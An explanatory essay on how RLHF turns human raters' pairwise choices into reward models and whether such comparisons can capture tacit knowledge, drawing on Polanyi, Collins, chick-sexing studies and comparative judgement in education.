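# Can pairwise preference comparisons capture tacit knowledge about good AI behavior?

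## How a rater's choice becomes a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to help the user, and it reproduces the harmful and biased writing in its training data. Developers then use RLHF, among other methods, to change how the model behaves. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to give answers more like the ones people choose.

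A preference comparison records a choice between two responses, made by a rater who was hired or invited to judge them. One argument for collecting comparisons instead of writing rules is that people often recognize good behavior without being able to define it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that a person uses it in acting or judging but cannot fully put it into words. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about another kind, knowledge of particular circumstances, which is what someone on the spot knows about a time, a place and the people in it. A rater can have a great deal of tacit knowledge and still know nothing about the circumstances of the person who wrote the prompt. Whether comparisons capture what people know about good behavior therefore depends on which kind of knowledge a case requires, and on what happens to the rater's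 judgment afterwards.

### A hospice nurse compares two answers

In an invented example, a user writes "My father has stopped eating. What should I do?" and a model produces two answers. Answer A covers the common causes of appetite loss, suggests small, calorie-rich meals and recommends a doctor's visit if the problem persists. Answer B opens with a sentence about how frightening this is to watch, asks whether the father was already ill and what his doctors have told the family, and lists the signs that call for same-day medical help. The rater, a hospice nurse who has had this conversation with hundreds of families, chooses B.

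She can tell that B is kind and useful. If a colleague asked her why, she might mention the tone or the question about the doctors, but a trainee who treated those remarks as rules would soon write a response that had a soft opening and a question and still made her wince. Her ability to recognize the better answer is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

She cannot know from experience whether this father is dying, depressed or ill with something treatable, and good advice depends on the answer. A family caring for a dying man may need permission to stop pressing food on him, but the same permission could do serious harm to a man with a treatable infection. The user may know which it is, and so may the father's doctor. This is knowledge of particular circumstances in Hayek's sense, and the nine-word prompt contains almost none of it.

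### From the prompt to the trained model

The procedure starts when a developer, or a data company working for one, picks a prompt. Prompts come from several places. According to the technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI trained the style of its MAI-Thinking-1 model on Copilot conversations, filtered to remove personal information, and on prompts written by outside vendors.

A model then writes two answers. Developers have usually already trained it on examples of questions with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert stresses that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models writes in its own style.

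The rater reads both answers under written instructions and chooses one. Many interfaces collect more than the choice itself. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but its researchers reduced each rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting a model to the data. If several raters judge the same pair, the developer also has to combine their verdicts. Coyne's philosophical study *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that a developer can pass on either the majority's choice or the percentage who made it. Lambert describes a smallish contract for this data as worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and buyers expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

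The developer now has a long list of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and uses it to train a reward model, which gives any answer to a prompt a single score. Developers generally build the reward model from a copy of the language model, as the introduction to Lambert's RLHF Book explains.

In the last stage, the language model writes many answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater has to read these answers. The nurse's choice between A and B now affects replies she will never see, to people asking about a mother's confusion or a husband's refusal to take his pills. Developers use a reward model because paying people to judge every answer would cost far too much. But any mistake in the scoring also gets repeated, and the RLHF Book warns that optimizing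 hard for a score that is at best a proxy tends to go wrong. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, most commonly with a method called Direct Preference Optimization. Coyne argues that nearly everything he says about raters applies to that method too.

### The formula that turns choices into scores

A choice is a yes-or-no event and a score is a number. To get from one to the other, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers to a given prompt, then

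P(B chosen over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1 and B at 2. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater chooses B is 1 / 1.37, or 73 per cent. Scores of 11 and 12 would give the same 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total penalty for bad predictions across all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. The nurse chose B, so the penalty is 0.31; if she had chosen A, it would have been 1.31. One choice changes the parameters only slightly, but the same parameters produce every score, so the adjustment also shifts the scores of other answers that resemble A or B.

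Elo ratings in chess use the same formula, in which the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the formula into modern RLHF, makes this comparison. It also adds a correction, an assumed 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. With or without this correction, the formula doesn't record why a rater preferred one response, and the score has no separate place for a doubt about the father's illness.

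### Why developers asked people to choose

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train software agents on tasks whose goals nobody could write down properly. Their examples were robots that clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer can write a simple formula that roughly captures a clean table, but an agent that maximises the formula will often fail to satisfy the person who wanted the table clean. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but this fails when the robot's body is nothing like a human one. In both cases, a person can still watch an attempt and recognise whether it is any good.

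Their experiments used simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and chose the better one, typically within three to five seconds. They could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers made 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour, and a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips. They saw no obvious way to write a reward for that movement by hand.

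This is good evidence that choices can convey a goal that is hard to specify, but nearly everything that mattered in these tasks was visible on the screen. The standard robotics rewards penalise large turning forces in the joints, and the researchers removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see such forces. The remaining tasks involved nothing like the nurse's difficulty with the father's diagnosis.

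Christiano and colleagues also preferred comparisons to marks out of ten because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. They report this from their experience with raters. Their experiment on the two formats used computer-generated labels, so it tested how well each format suits the learning algorithm, not people. Comparisons did much better on the robotics tasks, and neither format had a consistent advantage on the Atari games.

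The method moved from robots to text within a few years. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace its use in text from a 2019 project in which people picked the best of four continuations, through pairwise choices between summaries, to general question answering. They see the main risk in the move to text, because questions of value in language often lack the clear notion of success that control problems usually have.

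For text, the usual justification shifted a little. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that judging is far easier than generating, and that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Coyne quotes another common version, that RLHF suits intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate." Only this second claim has much to do with Polanyi. A proofreader finds errors more easily than she could write the book, but she can state the rule behind each correction, so her comparisons would save labor without conveying anything she couldn't put into words. Lambert's example of a typical question for preference data, "Which tone is kinder?", is closer to the nurse's situation, where someone can judge readily but can't readily state the rule.

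### Human comparisons in 2026

RLHF no longer has this ground to itself. Developers now train models on at least four other kinds of signal:

- **AI feedback**, in which another model does the choosing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents it as the answer to the bottleneck of human labelling.
- **Written principles**, such as the constitution in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have.
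- **Rubrics**, which break the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and the results add up to a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this extends training to open-ended tasks at the price of a strong dependence on the judge.
- **Automatically checked rewards**, for work such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with a known solution or run a test.

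Human judgments still play a large part alongside AI ones. Coyne calls RLHF the dominant method of its type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written for governments, finds that training for helpfulness and harmlessness relies mainly on human feedback, which it also calls a flawed proxy for beneficial behavior. Lambert writes in his chapter on preference data that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI comparisons in the latest models. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 describes post-training aimed at the values in the company's constitution. It also lists "preference selection" among the jobs of Anthropic's paid crowd workers, but gives no quantities.

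Microsoft AI's account of MAI-Thinking-1 describes combining a reward model, which supplies what the company calls the human preference signal, with AI judges and programs that check simple constraints such as a word limit. The judges are useful because engineers can redirect them without waiting for new human data. But their rubrics tend to make answers longer and more elaborately styled, which the reward model helps to restrain. A safety check overrides the reward model, so an answer that breaks the safety policy gets the minimum reward however well it reads. The engineers had reason to add this override, since in an audit the reward model had given at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8 per cent of the answers that broke the policy.

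Companies also use human comparisons to test finished models. Microsoft AI says in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that it values human preference data as a direct signal of whether better benchmark results make for a better experience. Arena, which runs a public website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, sells comparison tests to businesses. According to Lambert, it reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell them.

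Automatic checks are of little use for the question about the father, because no program can look up whether a reply is kind. Developers can use human comparisons or try to describe kindness in writing. In its style guide, Microsoft AI asks for "warmth without sycophancy", and its AI judges score answers 0, 1 or 2 on such qualities. The engineers found that these coarse scores worked better than finer scales or rubrics tailored to each prompt, which they attributed to the room coarse scores leave for interpretation. So even with a written standard, some of the judgment remains unwritten and comes from the AI judge.

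Other researchers try to infer written criteria from raters' choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method for models that handle images as well as text. For each human comparison, a model drafts candidate rubrics, five by default, and a verifier checks whether each one supports the person's choice. The rubrics that pass then guide an AI judge. A rubric can pass without stating the rater's reason. For example, "Asks about the diagnosis before giving advice" fits the nurse's choice of B, but she may have chosen B for its first sentence.

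## What Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge, and what capturing it would require

If someone asked the nurse for her real reason for choosing answer B, she might not give a better explanation than the one in the rubric. Polanyi's account explains how someone like her can still know what she is doing. He developed it at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and his most quoted statement of it, "we can know more than we can tell," comes from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

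### From clues to a whole

Most people can recognize a friend at a glance, but their description of him would fit many strangers. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explained this with two kinds of awareness. Someone who recognizes a friend attends to the face as a whole, which is focal awareness. She also relies on the eyes, the hairline and the set of the mouth without attending to them for their own sake, which is subsidiary awareness. She knows these details only through what they contribute to the face, so she can say whom she saw but not how she knew him. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi called this combining of clues "integration" and found it both in seeing an object and in discovering a scientific theory.

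Subsidiary awareness can be conscious. A skier racing downhill feels every part of his body but couldn't state the principles that keep him upright. People can also rely on clues they don't notice at all. Polanyi cites experiments in which people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when asked. Raters can likewise make good choices that they explain poorly.

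The same 1962 paper describes a way to elicit such knowledge through choices. British police kept a file of slides showing 550 facial features, and a witness picked the eyes, lips and chin that came closest to the face she remembered. The police then assembled a likeness from her selections. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works only because the witness can match each drawn feature against a memory she cannot describe. A preference comparison relies on the same ability, but the rater chooses between whole answers rather than single features.

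Polanyi thought the resulting picture could serve only as one clue among others. Even a real photograph might not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify his suspected accomplice from photographs, and recognized him only after watching a film of him walking about. A witness's choices can convey things she has no words for, but how much they convey depends on what she is shown.

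### Why spelling out the clues can destroy the skill

People can lose the use of a clue when they attend to it instead of relying on it. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke, and a pianist in *Personal Knowledge* falters when he turns his attention to his fingers. Anyone can produce a milder version by repeating the word "table" twenty times while listening closely to the sound, until the word loses its meaning. Polanyi considered this a point of logic as well as psychology, because a person who attends only to the clue cannot also be relying on it to attend to something else.

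Polanyi still thought analysis was useful. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, which helps in training. Taking a complex appearance apart also deepens a person's understanding of it, provided she puts it back together afterwards. But the list of parts is always incomplete, and a learner who has mastered every part must still find the knack of combining them. The nurse might underline each phrase that bothered her in answer A, then reread the whole answer and make a better judgment of it than before. If she instead scored empathy, clarity and accuracy separately and added up the scores, she would skip the step of rereading the whole answer.

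Some of what a person knows tacitly may survive being put into words. Chuma and colleagues distinguish tacit knowledge that the right question brings out from tacit knowledge that disappears when someone tries to state it. Polanyi was less clear about this. *Tacit Knowledge*, a short guide from the London School of Economics, describes him as moving between a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that people can follow rules without being able to specify them, and may do worse if they try to. The strong claim is that nobody could ever specify the rules.

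Developers need only the weak claim to justify asking the nurse to choose. The weak claim leaves open whether somebody else could later write down what her choices have in common. LSE argues that the strong claim would make artificial intelligence impossible, since no programmer could write the skill down as instructions. That follows for programs made of written rules, but a reward model learns from choices, so it might learn to judge as the nurse does even if no one could ever state how she does it.

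Written standards also depend on tacit knowledge. Polanyi held that people have to understand a statement before they can use it, and that all understanding is tacit. He called the rules of an art maxims, which help only people who can fit them into a practical grasp of that art. Microsoft AI's "warmth without sycophancy" is a maxim in this sense, because it helps only writers who can already tell warmth from sycophancy.

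The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. A medical student may know that appetite often fails near the end of life without knowing how to tell a family so. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that "knowing how" conflates several things, including doing something and doing it well. He also argued that nobody can know how to do something unless the question of how to do it has an answer, and that the program of a machine that reproduced the behavior would contain that answer. LSE replies that similar outputs can have different causes. A mechanical watch and a quartz watch show the same time, but taking one apart teaches you little about the other. A reward model might likewise reach the same judgments as the nurse through a different process.

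### How people learn to judge

When a blind man first uses a stick, he feels it jerk against his hand. With practice he stops noticing his palm and feels the curb at the far end. Polanyi called this indwelling, because the user comes to rely on the stick as he relies on his own body. Gulick, in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, explains that indwelling also covers empathy, because we come to know another person's thoughts by dwelling in their words and gestures and attending to what they mean. The nurse reads the two answers in a similar way, relying on the wording while she attends to what each answer would do to a frightened family.

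Polanyi called expert judgment of quality "connoisseurship", the skill of a wine taster or a doctor reading an X-ray. He thought it persists in science and technology only where nobody has managed to replace it with measurement. LSE notes that it can also become delusion and charlatanry. Being unable to explain a judgment is not evidence that it is good. A rater who always prefers the longer answer may be as unable to explain their judgment as the nurse. Anyone can check whether day-old chicks were sorted correctly by sex by waiting for the birds to grow up, but there is no such check on a judgment that one reply is kinder than another.

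People acquire this sort of skill by apprenticeship. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi thought this knowledge was useless until she had learned to apply it to patients. He wrote that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master unconsciously picks up even the rules that the master could not state. He concluded that an art is lost for good if nobody practises it for a generation. Even a willing teacher can only point to examples, and the pupil has to work out what they have in common.

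RLHF resembles an apprenticeship in that the reward model gets examples without a definition and has to generalize from them. But a trainee in a hospice also sees the nurse begin a sentence and abandon it, or go back the next morning to a family she misjudged. The dataset contains only the nurse's verdicts on finished texts. The trainee also makes attempts, and the nurse corrects them. In RLHF the language model makes the attempts, and the reward model, which was trained on the nurse's verdicts, corrects them in her place.

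### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent some 45 years following the physicists searching for gravitational waves, divided tacit knowledge into types according to why it remains unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could state but hasn't. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate it with an early gas laser. Scientists who built one from circuit diagrams naturally stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short enough for the laser to work, though the explanation became common knowledge only later. The nurse may have relational knowledge about answer A. Suppose nearly every family she meets has tried small,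 calorie-rich meals before asking for help. She has never mentioned this because nobody has asked, and a developer could learn it from her in a five-minute interview.

Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. A rater listening to a voice assistant may hear that the pause before "I'm sorry" is slightly too long without being able to say how long it lasted, but an engineer could measure it. Collins thinks science could in principle make all such knowledge explicit, and that a machine that performed the task would show this is possible.

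Societies differ on whether a long pause sounds cold or respectful. Collins calls knowledge of such norms collective tacit knowledge, which a community holds and individuals acquire by taking part in its life. People need this knowledge to judge how plainly an assistant may speak of death to a stranger, when a joke is welcome, or when a polite phrase has begun to sound evasive. The standard changes with the community's norms, so a person who leaves for twenty years can come back with poor judgment even if they remember the old norms perfectly.

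Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, thinks Collins concedes too much by treating only collective tacit knowledge as resistant to explanation. Following Polanyi, he thinks people integrate clues in bodily skills just as they do in social ones. He sees something similar in neural networks, which combine many inputs through hidden layers that engineers cannot readily translate into rules. On his view, a machine could therefore acquire a skill without making it explicit to anyone. The disagreement matters more for the theory of mind than for RLHF, since a developer who wants a reward model to detect an awkward pause doesn't need to know how it does so.

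### What would count as capturing a judgment

A model might capture the nurse's judgment in at least three senses. The least demanding is agreement, in which the model picks the same answers as she does on new cases like the ones it learned from. The second is transfer, in which it judges well in cases unlike those. The third is keeping in step, in which its judgments change as the norms of her community change.

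Agreement is easy to measure. Developers set aside some comparisons, train the reward model on the rest and count how many of the set-aside choices it predicts correctly. The articulability gap also measures agreement. It is how much better a model predicts judgments when it learns from them directly than when it has only written criteria and programmed checks.

A model can reach high agreement with a poor grasp of the task. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image model that correctly labelled pictures of horses by responding to a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in the dataset. The researchers took their test pictures from the same dataset, so the model passed.

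The nurse's comparisons could produce the same result. Suppose she judges 1,000 pairs of answers about patients who are ill at home. In each pair, exactly one answer opens with a sentence of sympathy, and she chooses it 950 times. A reward model that scored answers only on whether they opened with sympathy would match her choices about 95 per cent of the time on similar pairs. If a user then wrote that his mother had taken twice her dose of morphine and was hard to wake, the nurse would choose a reply that begins by telling him to call an ambulance, but the reward model would give a higher score to one that begins by saying how frightening this must be.

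A better reward model might handle the overdose, and every other situation that hospice nurses face in 2026, correctly and still come to disagree with nurses later. Over the next few years, for example, hospice staff might turn against praising patients for "fighting" their illness, because it suggests that those who die didn't fight hard enough. The nurse would pick up this change from her colleagues, perhaps without noticing, but the reward model wouldn't, because its parameters are fixed after training. It would still score just as well on the old test comparisons, because they record what nurses used to think.

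The developer can collect new comparisons and retrain the model. This may keep the model up to date with the community's norms without making it better at unfamiliar cases, and neither ability guarantees the other. The model also still depends on people who take part in the community and on how often someone asks them. That dependence hardly matters for relational knowledge, such as the fact about calorie-rich meals. But someone who has collective knowledge has to keep up with the community, and a single round of comparisons records its norms as of one date.

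### Can language models have tacit knowledge at all?

Budding argues that large language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. For Davies, tacit knowledge requires more than conforming to a rule, but it doesn't require storing the rule as a statement. For example, a program that sorts cats from dogs might give answers on ordinary pictures that fit both a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils. To have tacit knowledge of one of these rules, it needs an internal structure that produces the answers according to that rule.

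Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. One common mechanism must handle all the cases that belong together, such as every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is. And inputs with related meanings must share a property that activates this mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations failed the last condition, because the same word produces different patterns of activity in different contexts. Budding relaxes this condition for language models, which represent words and phrases as points in a space with many dimensions. She considers it enough that related inputs lie close together in that space.

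Her main evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) edited an early language model, GPT-J. They altered the weights that seemed to store a fact, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The new location carried over to paraphrases, and most unrelated facts stayed as they were, which is roughly what a common mechanism would produce. If the model had simply memorized sentences, the edit should have changed its response to only one of them.

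Budding acknowledges limits to this argument. The edits sometimes failed to spread, or spread too far. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't establish where the model stores a fact. Her relaxed condition also relies on the same editing experiments as the claim about a common mechanism, so the two conditions have less independent support than they appear to.

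Even if Budding is right, Davies's definition makes knowledge tacit because of how a system stores it, whereas Polanyi was interested in what a knower cannot tell. Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so that fact is not tacit in Polanyi's sense. Budding also leaves aside whether the stored structure counts as knowledge. Her argument bears most directly on transfer, because a model with a general mechanism is more likely to handle unfamiliar cases than one with a list of memorized answers. Researchers could run the same kind of test on the nurse's reward model by altering whatever responds to sympathetic openings and seeing which of its outputs change.

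Collins and Thorne ask how a model could come to share a community's judgment. Collins once sent gravitational wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. It looked professional, and one recipient praised its clear text and figures. But the physicists ignored it because they hadn't heard of the author or the journal, its citations came from a small group of people who cited each other, and it belonged to a familiar type of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such decisions during their training and through years of conversation in small, trusting groups. Language models learn mainly from written text and don't take part in those conversations.

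The physicists put most of their reasons into words when Collins asked. But a list of reasons would not tell an outsider how much each one counts, or when a strange idea from a respected colleague deserves a hearing, so the claim that their judgment is largely tacit still stands. A related study, *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), is less persuasive on this point. It found that models made bizarre suggestions about detecting gravitational waves because they lacked the outlook that comes from working on the experiment. One example of what they missed is that a large detector can't be turned to face another way. That fact is easy to state, so the models may have lacked only relational knowledge.

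Collins and Thorne also ran a test, around the last week of April 2025, based on the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching raises the probability of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 language models recommended switching, and none of their answers took into account that a survivor might prefer a goat. All ten human answers that the researchers kept did take this into account.

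This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the human respondents, which made the apocalypse stand out as the new element. They also discarded four of the 14 human replies, two that gave no reasons and two that got stuck on the original problem. Anyone can explain in a sentence why a goat is valuable after an apocalypse, so the test shows whether a model notices an unstated circumstance but provides little evidence about collective knowledge.

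Collins and Thorne think the models' reasoning seems to have improved mainly because people have since written about the puzzles, or because developers have added corrections by hand. They expect models to pass the apocalypse version for the same reasons. But they report that ChatGPT easily handled another of Collins's variants, in which the goats defecate on the way into their boxes, and they say they don't know how.

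A mathematical discovery contradicts Collins and Thorne's broader claim that models fail on questions nobody has discussed in writing. Chuma and colleagues cite a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, that someone found with the Fable AI model and announced in July 2026. Collins and Thorne do allow for machine discoveries in fields whose methods are so settled that research amounts to solving puzzles. The discovery also doesn't undermine their narrower argument about community norms, because anyone can confirm the counterexample with a brief calculation, but no calculation can confirm that hospice staff would find a reply kind. However, Collins has been wrong about such limits before. Lowney recalls that Collins expected computers never to drive in traffic because he thought driving took social knowledge, but they now do.

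The narrower argument concerns what models can currently learn from, and Collins and Thorne accept that this could change. They see no reason why human trainers could not pass on elements of a community's spoken discourse. Comparisons made by hospice nurses are one way to do this. They can also imagine placing a model inside an expert group to learn from its conversation. But they insist that learning from a community takes structured exposure, and they give Collins himself as an example. After 45 years among the gravitational wave physicists, he still couldn't make all their judgments because he had never served an apprenticeship in physics. A reward model starts with much less than he had, since the nurse's comparisons contain none of the conversations in which she learned to make them.

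## Evidence that people can show by choosing what they cannot say

The nurse's comparisons don't record how she learned to judge, but they could still capture what she learned, which is the strongest argument for collecting them. When she chooses between two replies about the father, she can draw on everything she has picked up from hundreds of families, including clues she doesn't know she uses, without having to put any of it into words. If a developer gave her a scoring sheet instead, her judgment would count only on the points its author had thought of.

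People who study school examinations make the same argument about essays. Bramley's *Editorial* (2022) for an exam board's research journal says that one presumed advantage of quick comparisons is that they give examiners' implicit expertise "free rein", without needing rules for scoring qualities that are hard to specify. Walland (2022), in *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering*, quotes an older statement of the idea, which matches Polanyi's account of connoisseurship. Hamp-Lyons wrote in 1990 that a text has qualities beyond the sum of its countable elements, and that only selected and trained readers can recognize them.

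If the argument is right, skilled judges should be accurate even when they can't give reasons, and their choices should contain information that interviews and written criteria miss. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly outside AI.

### Chick sexing

Egg producers have no use for male chicks and want to remove them before paying to feed them, but males and females look almost the same on the day they hatch. According to *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), the Japanese found a visible difference only in the late 1920s, and schools for chick sexers opened in Washington and California in 1934. The sexer squeezes the chick to open its vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and drops the chick into the tray for males or the tray for females.

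Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed five professional chick sexers, who reported a best accuracy averaging 99.4 per cent at about 960 birds an hour. These figures are credible because hatcheries paid for each correctly sexed bird and kept careful records. The sexers said they needed about ten weeks to reach 95 per cent accuracy and several years to learn the rarest types.

In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey reports that experts say they have no idea how they decide in many cases. He quotes one sexer as saying of a bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Philosophers are interested in such cases because the sexer seems to know something without being able to justify it. Some of the sexers in the 1987 study could say more, describing the male bump as round and the female one as pointy.

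Biederman and Shiffrar wanted to know how much of the skill they could write down on a sheet of paper. They gave 18 pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered. In the circled areas, they saw that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. They then wrote instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, which took about a minute to read.

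Novices scored 60.5 per cent before reading the sheet and 84 per cent on the same pictures afterwards. A second group of novices, who took the test twice without instructions, went from 59 to 54 per cent. The professionals scored 72 per cent. After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, with the correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rising from 0.21 to 0.82.

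This doesn't mean that anyone can outdo a professional after a minute's reading, because none of the sexers had ever worked from pictures, and these came from a 1941 article meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. With a live chick, sexers can vary the pressure and watch the bump change shape. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how often each type occurs, expected accuracy was about 84 per cent for the professionals and 90 per cent for the instructed novices. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer who is right 99.4 per cent of the time earns about 78 cents per hundred birds, while one who is right 90 per cent of the time owes the hatchery $2.60.

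The result gives mixed support for preference comparisons. The sexers' unexplained judgments were extremely accurate, as the argument predicts, but much of what they hadn't put into words could be stated once someone else studied what they pointed at. Horsey thinks this is typical. He argues that expert recognition feels like a single impression but depends on separate cues that experts can't observe in themselves. His best evidence comes from reading. In experiments, people asked whether a word named a flower often said yes to "rows", so they must have been converting letters into sounds, although most readers believe they recognize whole words at a glance.

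Polanyi would have agreed that the cues exist, but he doubted that a list of them could replace the act of combining them. The chick study doesn't fully rule out that doubt. Sexers told Biederman and Shiffrar that they matched birds to remembered types, and one counted 45 types for each sex. The researchers suspected that sexers use this matching for the rare birds in which the simple difference in shape isn't visible. Even so, they thought an album of labelled pictures could teach those types much faster.

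A developer might similarly find an unstated rule behind the nurse's choices, but the analogy has two limits. First, experts checked trainee sexers' judgments of live birds, and colleagues who disagreed about a bird could cut it open. Judgments of kindness have no such check. Second, sexers judge one bird at a time, so their success shows how good an unexplained judgment can be, but it isn't evidence that pairs are a good way to collect such judgments.

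### Comparing scripts instead of marking them

The evidence about pairs comes mainly from education, where researchers call the method comparative judgment. It goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 published a way to turn choices between pairs into positions on a scale. He used it for things with no physical measure, including the excellence of handwriting and the seriousness of crimes. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal curve. In the simplest version of his law, impressions of every item vary by the same amount and independently of one another, so that

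P(B chosen over A) = Φ((s(B) − s(A)) / (σ√2))

where s is an item's position on the scale, σ is the spread of the impressions and Φ gives the area under the normal curve up to that point. The Bradley–Terry formula has almost the same shape and is easier to compute. Examiners and AI developers therefore convert choices into scores in practically the same way.

In a modern exercise, an examiner sees two scripts at a time and chooses the better one, usually without a mark scheme. Each script appears in several comparisons, usually made by more than one examiner, and the model turns the results into scores. It doesn't matter if one examiner is harsher than another, as long as they would put the scripts in the same order. Bramley wrote in 2022 that companies were using the method at scale in England to assess schoolchildren's writing, although it was still not a mainstream technique.

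The scores tend to be reliable, which roughly means that new judgments would produce much the same order. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, cite an overview of 16 exercises in which reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Marking essays against a rubric is typically less reliable. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also advise researchers to require a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

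Reliability alone is weak evidence of expertise, since examiners could agree perfectly in preferring neat handwriting. Better evidence comes from studies that test what the scores correlate with. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, review a decade of such work by their own group, mostly on mathematics. When research mathematicians chose between students' definitions of proof, they favored definitions that fit what philosophers of mathematics say about proof. In secondary schools, pupils' numeracy predicted their comparative judgement scores on open-ended mathematics tasks, but their writing skill did not. Among primary pupils, both predicted the scores, so some judges were probably rewarding good writing.

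Jones and Inglis also describe comparisons made by postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16. Their scores were unreliable and correlated only modestly with the mathematicians'. This supports the case for comparisons more directly than the reliability figures do, because if anyone could produce the same scores, the mathematicians' choices would not reflect their expertise.

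### The dispute over validity

Some advocates go further and define quality as the experts' collective choice. Pollitt, who introduced comparative judgment to educational assessment in England, asked what could be more valid than judging one piece of work to be more creative than another, especially if many judges agree. Kelly and her colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and point out that its supporters rarely explain who counts as an expert. Researchers sometimes exclude judges whose choices don't fit the rest, which is hard to defend if every expert's view is supposed to contribute to the standard.

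Their most damaging example is a study in which teachers and students separately compared reports of a chemistry experiment. The teachers prioritized scientific explanation and the students prioritized recalling facts. Both groups' scores were highly reliable, at 0.874 for the teachers and 0.893 for the students. It is easy to say whose standard to use in that study, but it might not be for the two replies about the father, because hospice nurses and members of the public could each be consistent and still disagree with each other. A reward model fitted to either group could predict that group's choices well, but its accuracy would not show which group to hire.

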